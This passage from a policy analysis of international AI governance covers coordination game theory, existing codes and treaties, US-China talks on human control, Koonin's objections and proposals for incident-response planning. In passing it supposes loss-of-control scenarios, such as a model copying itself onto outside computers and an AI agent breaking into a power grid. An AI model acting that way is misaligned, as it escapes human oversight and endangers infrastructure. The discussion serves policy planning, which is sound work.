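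Three countries are too few to show which timing works best. They also differ in their industries, subsidies, languages and relations with Washington, and any of these differences could outweigh the effect of a year-old law. The GDPR studies could compare thousands of deals and companies before and after enforcement began, whereas South Korea has not yet begun enforcing its fines. Low investment may also be a cause of delay rather than a result, since a government that fears losing investment may postpone its law.

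### Choosing between Washington, Brussels and Beijing

South Korea, Japan and the United Kingdom all have to live with decisions made by larger powers. The philosopher Mathias Risse argues in *A Commentary on Why Global AI Governance is Failing Human Rights* that AI rules serve human rights only if a government can enforce them in practice on the main companies, has substantial AI development on its own territory, and is truly committed to rights. In Risse's view, no major power meets more than two of these conditions. China can enforce its rules and builds powerful AI, but subordinates rights to Communist Party control. The United States has the technology but weak governance. The EU has the strongest commitment to rights but builds few of the models it regulates.

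Risse calls this a trilemma for countries outside the three blocs, because aligning with any of them has significant drawbacks. But Risse accepts that a single country could in principle meet all three conditions, so it is not strictly a trilemma. The account of the United States also needs updating, because the June order on Fable showed that the US government can control a frontier company very effectively when it wants to. For an ally, the danger that the United States will use this power without consulting anyone is as great as the danger that it will not use it at all.

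The costs depend on what a country takes from each bloc. A country that relies on American models may lose them overnight, as users of Fable did. If it copies European rules, its exporters can reuse much of their compliance work, but its smaller market gives it less influence over American developers than the EU has. Chinese companies publish models that anyone can download and run, so no foreign government can switch them off, but a country that uses them has no supplier to call when something goes wrong. Risse worries mainly that China exports surveillance systems designed to give governments as much information as possible about their populations, with few protections for rights.

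In practice, countries mix these options. South Korea's rules on everyday uses resemble Europe's, its frontier threshold matches California's, and its companies still have to follow the EU's Act when they sell there. South Korea is also trying to depend less on others. Park Jong-jin (2026) reports in *National AI Model Project Reorganised Into Two Tracks* that the government has redirected its national model project towards frontier AI, aiming to surpass the open models of Chinese companies such as Alibaba and Moonshot AI. If the project succeeds, the science ministry will have to enforce safety duties against developers it has paid to catch up.

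## Proposals for coordinated, human-centric rules

Countries that depend on foreign AI developers have the most to gain from common rules. A rule that the United States, Europe and Asia all adopted could protect people whose own governments have little power over frontier companies. It could also spare those companies duplicate requirements and remove their incentive to move to the country with the weakest rules.

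The saving from removing duplicate duties is probably the smallest of these benefits. If five jurisdictions each required a separate annual audit costing $1 million, a developer would pay $5 million a year. If four of them accepted the fifth's audit and charged $50,000 each to process it, the developer would pay $1.2 million. The $3.8 million saved would be less than 0.04% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in annual revenue.

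The risk that investment will move abroad is a better reason to coordinate. Suppose countries A and B are each deciding whether to adopt a safety rule. A dangerous model can hurt people anywhere, so each country's rule is worth 3 to A and 3 to B. A country that adopts the rule pays 1 to comply. If only one country adopts it, investment worth 3 moves to the other.

| | B adopts the rule | B does not |
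|---|---|---|
| A adopts the rule | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets −1, B gets 6 |
| A does not | A gets 6, B gets −1 | Both get 0 |

Each country is better off without the rule whatever the other does, so neither adopts it and both get 0 instead of 5. Jia and colleagues had this prisoner's dilemma in mind when they argued for coordination on privacy law.

The result depends on companies being able to escape a rule by moving. If A's rule instead covers every model that people in A can use, as Anderljung and colleagues suggested, adopting it alone is worth 2 to A. National laws of this kind can therefore achieve some of what a treaty would, but only for models that companies offer to customers. A developer that reserves its best model for internal use can still choose which country to keep it in.

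### Four ways to coordinate

Governments can keep separate laws and still share technical standards. If South Korea and New York accepted the same test of whether a model helps people make biological weapons, a developer could run it once. Experts would first have to agree on what to measure, and the EU's late standards for high-risk systems show how long that can take. The science may not be ready either. Britain's AI Security Institute says current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). A detailed standard written now could commit many countries to a poor test.

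Mutual recognition means that one regulator accepts an audit carried out for another. For this to work, their laws must require auditors to check similar things, and each regulator must trust the other's auditors. The Illinois audit covers only compliance, so it could not replace an audit of whether a company's safety framework is good enough. Regulators would also need the power to reject reports from a careless auditor.

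A common minimum is the international version of a federal floor. It requires governments to agree on much less than a single complete law would. But because each government may add its own duties, a common minimum does more to prevent a race to the bottom than to reduce paperwork.

The most demanding option is a treaty with verification, under which countries promise to limit something and let others check. In the example above, a country that secretly drops the rule gets 6 instead of 5. A treaty deters this only if the penalty, multiplied by the chance of being caught, is more than 1. The penalty must therefore be above 2 if inspectors would catch half of all cheats, and above 10 if they would catch one in ten. Few countries would accept or impose a penalty as harsh as the second.

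### What the existing texts bind anyone to do

The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted its AI Principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. Under these nonbinding principles, AI should respect human rights, and people should be able to override it if it threatens to cause undue harm. In October 2023, the G7's Hiroshima process produced a voluntary code of conduct, under which developers of advanced AI should test models, report incidents and invest in security. The OECD publishes companies' own accounts of how they follow the code.

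The companies that signed the Seoul commitments of May 2024, including one from China, promised to publish safety frameworks and set limits on severe risks. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those limits. This last promise is stricter than anything in the three American state frontier laws, but each company sets its own limits and nobody can fine it for breaking the commitments.

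The Council of Europe's convention on AI, a treaty that opened for signature in September 2024, takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members. It binds only the countries that ratify it. Those countries must make sure that public authorities' use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also address the risks from private companies, but can choose how.

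The convention mostly excludes national defence and research on systems that are not yet available for use. It therefore does little to govern frontier models that developers are still training or testing, and some of the worst dangers might first appear at that stage.

Britain's proposed Manchester Compact focuses more directly on frontier models. *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, lists four "guardrails". People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve science and medicine and stay out of the hands of bad actors. The AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in mid-December 2026.

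Some of these four aims are closer to being ready for law than others. California already requires incident reports, so countries could make that duty binding soon. A guarantee that humans can always step in depends on safety methods that the institute itself says may not work on future models. It would be premature for the compact to make that guarantee a legal duty at the same time as incident reporting.

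What rules forbid, who checks compliance and who can complain are better tests of whether they are "human-centric" than their stated aims, since almost every government says its rules serve people.

| Text | What it forbids | Who checks | Who can complain |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD principles | Nothing | Nobody with power over companies | No route |
| Hiroshima code | Nothing enforceable | Companies report on themselves | No route |
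| Seoul commitments | Models whose risks exceed the company's own limits | Mainly the company | No route |
| Council of Europe convention | No named practice, but countries must consider bans | National bodies and a conference of member countries | People whose rights AI affects, through national authorities |
| Manchester Compact (proposed) | Not yet settled | Independent experts | No route announced |

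Of the five, only the convention gives ordinary people somewhere to take a complaint. The EU's AI Act does better than all five because it bans particular practices, lets officials fine companies and lets people complain to a national authority. But the EU has postponed most of the Act's protections against harmful high-risk systems. The table is also a little unfair to the Seoul commitments, because a right to complain can help a rejected job applicant, but preventing deaths from an engineered virus requires someone to stop the developer beforehand.

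### What Washington and Beijing have put in writing

The clearest written commitment that the United States and China have made on human control concerns nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use them, and both governments published the statement. The statement does not limit how either country trains or sells AI.

Xi visited Washington in September 2026 and called for AI to stay "under human control" while Donald Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The written results were modest. The only item on AI in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, sets up a dialogue about risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, but does not mention human control. CBS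 News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments announced the channel. The White House also said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the ministry's English text calls it AI.

The channel could still be useful. If an AI agent from one country broke into a power grid in the other, a quick call might stop officials from mistaking an accident for an attack. But the ministry's list does not define an incident or require either country to report one.

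The two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi again called for human control. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), China said in its own account of the talks, not in a joint commitment, that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

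The claim that Trump and Xi agreed on military AI rests on an interview Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave CNBC on 20 November. He said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). No written statement released after the talks contained this agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026).

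Bessent also described the agreement in two ways, one covering "any military decisions" and the other only "major" operations. A drone that chose its own target in a small skirmish might break the first version but not the second. The word "involved" could mean that a person approves each strike or only that a person switched the system on. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither government has explained how the agreement will work.

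China is also building relationships that do not depend on Washington. Asia Times (2026) reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July. If those countries adopt Chinese standards while American allies adopt others, more coordination within each group could leave the world with two incompatible systems.

### Koonin's three obstacles

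The physicist Steven Koonin, a former US energy official, doubts that any broad agreement to restrain frontier AI could work. In *Regulating AI Development*, Koonin (2026) accepts that countries can regulate how people use AI within their borders, but objects to attempts to limit the development of more capable models worldwide.

Verification is the first obstacle. Building nuclear weapons takes uranium or plutonium and large industrial plants, which inspectors can visit and satellites can photograph. Biological weapons are harder to detect, but companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences. Koonin thinks AI is harder still, because anyone can copy a model in seconds, a data centre training one looks like a data centre forecasting the weather, and a bedroom might serve as a laboratory.

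That argument is persuasive for smaller models but overstated for frontier models, which take a huge number of advanced chips to train. The US government clearly thinks it can control those chips. AsiaOne reports that four days before Bessent's interview, the Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to them, including in data centres abroad. Inspectors could therefore find the places where someone might be training a frontier model, though Koonin is right that they would still need to look inside to know what the chips were doing. The number of places to inspect will also grow as cheaper methods produce more capable models.

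The second obstacle is self-interest. Koonin argues that countries keep agreements only when doing so requires little sacrifice, and cites the repeated failure to meet climate targets. AI also brings military power, which increases the temptation to cheat. In Koonin's view, secretive governments would break the agreement while open democracies complied, so it would weaken the countries it was meant to protect.

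International coordination has sometimes worked. Under the Montreal Protocol, nearly every country has phased out most of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, partly because substitutes were available. A government might also want limits on its own AI companies whatever its rivals do, because its own country may be the first to suffer if a developer loses control of a model. But that risk gives a government no reason to give up a model it believes it can control.

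The remaining obstacle Koonin identifies is that AI is so useful. Few people lose anything when their government gives up nuclear weapons, but doctors, farmers and programmers would all lose something if it gave up better AI, and they would press the government to break the agreement. This is a strong objection to a long pause in development but a weak one to incident reports or audits, which leave the models available and give users no obvious reason to object.

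Koonin's proposals are closer to the coordinated approach than the argument's title suggests. American developers would have to keep detailed records of their tests and incidents and let a government body see them in confidence. Countries would agree on a few narrow bans, such as bans on AI that designs biological or chemical weapons or that attacks the systems controlling nuclear weapons. Few people benefit from those uses, so the third obstacle mostly disappears. Compliance would still be hard to verify, because a model that designs medicines may also be able to design poisons.

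Other researchers at the Hoover Institution, where Koonin works, disagree. Koonin notes that the historian Niall Ferguson wants a rapid US-China détente built on AI arms control. Philip Zelikow, Eric Schmidt and colleagues prefer a coalition that detects threats and builds defences. This coalition would need much less cooperation from China, but it would not stop a Chinese company from building a dangerous model, and Chinese leaders might take it as a reason to speed up.

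### Waiting for a crisis

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), a research paper from the British think tank Chatham House, argues that serious international cooperation may come only after a disaster. It describes a deadlock in which each country has a reason to hold back. The United States can regulate its own companies and has little reason to let others do so. China cannot accept outside inspection of its models' weights and training. Smaller countries want access to American or Chinese AI and fear that strict rules would put it at risk.

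International bodies are too weak to break the deadlock. Chatham House warns that the United Nations, which works by consensus, tends to settle for the least that all its members will accept. Regulators also lack money. Britain gave its AI Safety Institute £100 million for its first two years, which the paper says is less than the major companies' laboratories spend in a week.

A crisis can change this. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, countries signed binding conventions on nuclear safety that the Cold War had blocked. The financial crisis of 2007–08 led to stricter rules for banks. According to the paper, such openings close quickly, and what governments achieve depends on whether they see the event as a shared crisis, whether someone has an accepted authority to act, whether channels for cooperation already exist, and whether the main participants' interests align.

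The paper does not call a crisis desirable, and Chatham House warns that one could produce badly designed rules if nobody has prepared. Chernobyl and the financial crisis were chosen as examples because new rules followed them, so they can show that a disaster sometimes leads to cooperation, but not how often it does or whether cooperation requires one.

Smaller shocks may be enough to prompt more limited steps. Claude Mythos Preview changed opinion in Washington without causing a disaster. Burnham announced the push for a compact days after a cyberattack on Britain's work and pensions ministry, which the Prime Minister's Office said AI tools had probably made possible. In *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, Chesterman and Hall (2026) reject waiting altogether and want countries to start building an international AI agency. An agency would be most useful if it were in place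 before a crisis, but the deadlock Chatham House describes also makes it hard to create one now.

Britain faces the same difficulty with its compact. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can lead on global guardrails but needs the United States and China to join. An earlier Chatham House comment, republished in Wired-Gov's *Do AI summits work?* (2026), describes smaller and regional meetings as more promising than huge summits. A small group could agree sooner on how to report incidents, but a rule that left out the United States and China would miss most frontier developers unless it covered every model on sale to the group's citizens.

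### Plans written before an emergency

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes a way to prepare for disasters that prevention fails to stop. Companies' safety frameworks concentrate on prevention and include little about how companies, governments and others would act together if it failed. Each of these parties has little reason to fix this alone, because it would pay for the preparation while everyone shared the benefit.

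Uncertainty makes the problem worse. Mengesha cites climate experiments in which players could avoid a catastrophe by contributing enough to a common fund. When they did not know how much was enough, cooperation collapsed, even among people who wanted it. Frontier companies have the same difficulty if they disagree about which risks are unacceptable and do not know how others will respond.

Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry, run by a public authority. An independent panel would write scenarios, such as a model that copies itself onto outside computers but cannot improve itself. Developers, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file an if-then plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would compare the plans, point out gaps and run drills.

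Suppose a developer plans to ask its cloud provider to shut down the copied model within an hour, but the provider plans to wait for a court order. Each plan seems reasonable alone, but together they leave the model running. The registry would reveal this conflict before an emergency. It would also be easier to adopt early than a rule based on a disputed estimate of risk, because the two companies would not have to agree on how likely the scenario is.

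The idea borrows from other fields. International health rules require countries to report certain outbreaks within a fixed time. The International Atomic Energy Agency has a standard scale for nuclear accidents, so officials do not have to argue about terms during an emergency. Each American infrastructure sector has a lead agency that brings companies together. AI is harder to fit into such systems because a single incident can involve hacking, biology and psychological harm at the same time.

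Mengesha suggests rewarding good plans with lighter regulation, public computing power or government contracts. Companies might also post a bond that they would lose if they failed to act as promised. The bond would have to exceed the cost of keeping the promise, because a company that would lose $50 million by withdrawing a model will not do so to save a $10 million bond. Someone would also have to decide, during an emergency, whether the agreed trigger had occurred. Publishing every plan could help attackers, so Mengesha would restrict access.

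Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) led a broader study, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, for the World Internet Conference, a China-based organisation. Contributors came from Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei as well as European institutions. The study uses public information to assess 24 countries' preparedness for frontier AI risks on 22 indicators.

Most countries had done better at setting up institutions than at testing models or checking compliance. Fewer than 30% (at most seven) had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Public documents can omit confidential arrangements, but they can also make a country's oversight look stronger than it is when a law has been passed but not yet enforced.

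The report recommends five kinds of joint work:

- evaluations whose results other countries can compare and review
- checks on whether developers keep their safety commitments
- shared incident reports and joint responses
- oversight of AI agents and open models
- training and tools for countries with less expertise

The checks on developers are the report's most surprising proposal, given its many Chinese contributors and Chatham House's view that China cannot accept intrusive inspection. But the report does not represent any government's position, and it leaves out military AI, where inspection would be hardest. Its proposals for incidents are probably the easiest to start with, because a country could describe a fault to others without handing over a model's weights.

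Countries have already shared evidence through the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 30 of them backed. Agreeing on what is known is much easier than agreeing on what to forbid, but it is difficult to agree on prohibitions without first agreeing on the evidence.

### Weak rules, shared mistakes and local experiments

Common rules can be too weak. If every country has a veto, the country that wants the least regulation decides how strict the rules are. This does little damage if countries can still adopt stricter rules of their own, but a lot if the agreement prevents that or if governments treat a weak text as proof that they have dealt with the problem.

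Common rules can also spread one mistake everywhere, as happened among the states with California's definition of a critical incident. Suppose each of three regulators has a 20% chance of leaving a particular danger out of its law. If they write separately and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If they share one text, it is 20%. Real laws are rarely independent, so separate drafting helps less than this suggests. Governments can also put their best experts to work on a shared text, which might halve the chance of a mistake, but in this example that would still leave it at 10%.

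Local experiments limit the damage from a bad rule and can teach other governments what to avoid. Colorado's first AI Act caused confusion in one state, but the same rules in a treaty would have caused confusion in every country that joined, and changing them would have required all those countries to agree. A single government can also start trying compulsory audits or a spending threshold much sooner than an international conference could.

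State experiments with frontier AI rules can show what a rule costs and how many incidents companies report under it, but they can seldom show whether it prevents catastrophes, which are too rare to compare between states. A developer that follows the strictest state's rule everywhere also extends the experiment worldwide.

Governments could get much of the benefit of both approaches by agreeing on measurements before they agree on limits. If every jurisdiction used the same incident form and the same definition of training compute, one could require annual audits while another relied on whistleblowers, and each could see what the other had found. A common minimum could then include the duties that had worked. Shared measurements would do little to stop a race to the bottom in the meantime, so governments that consider the danger urgent would still have reason to agree on a few basic duties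 now.
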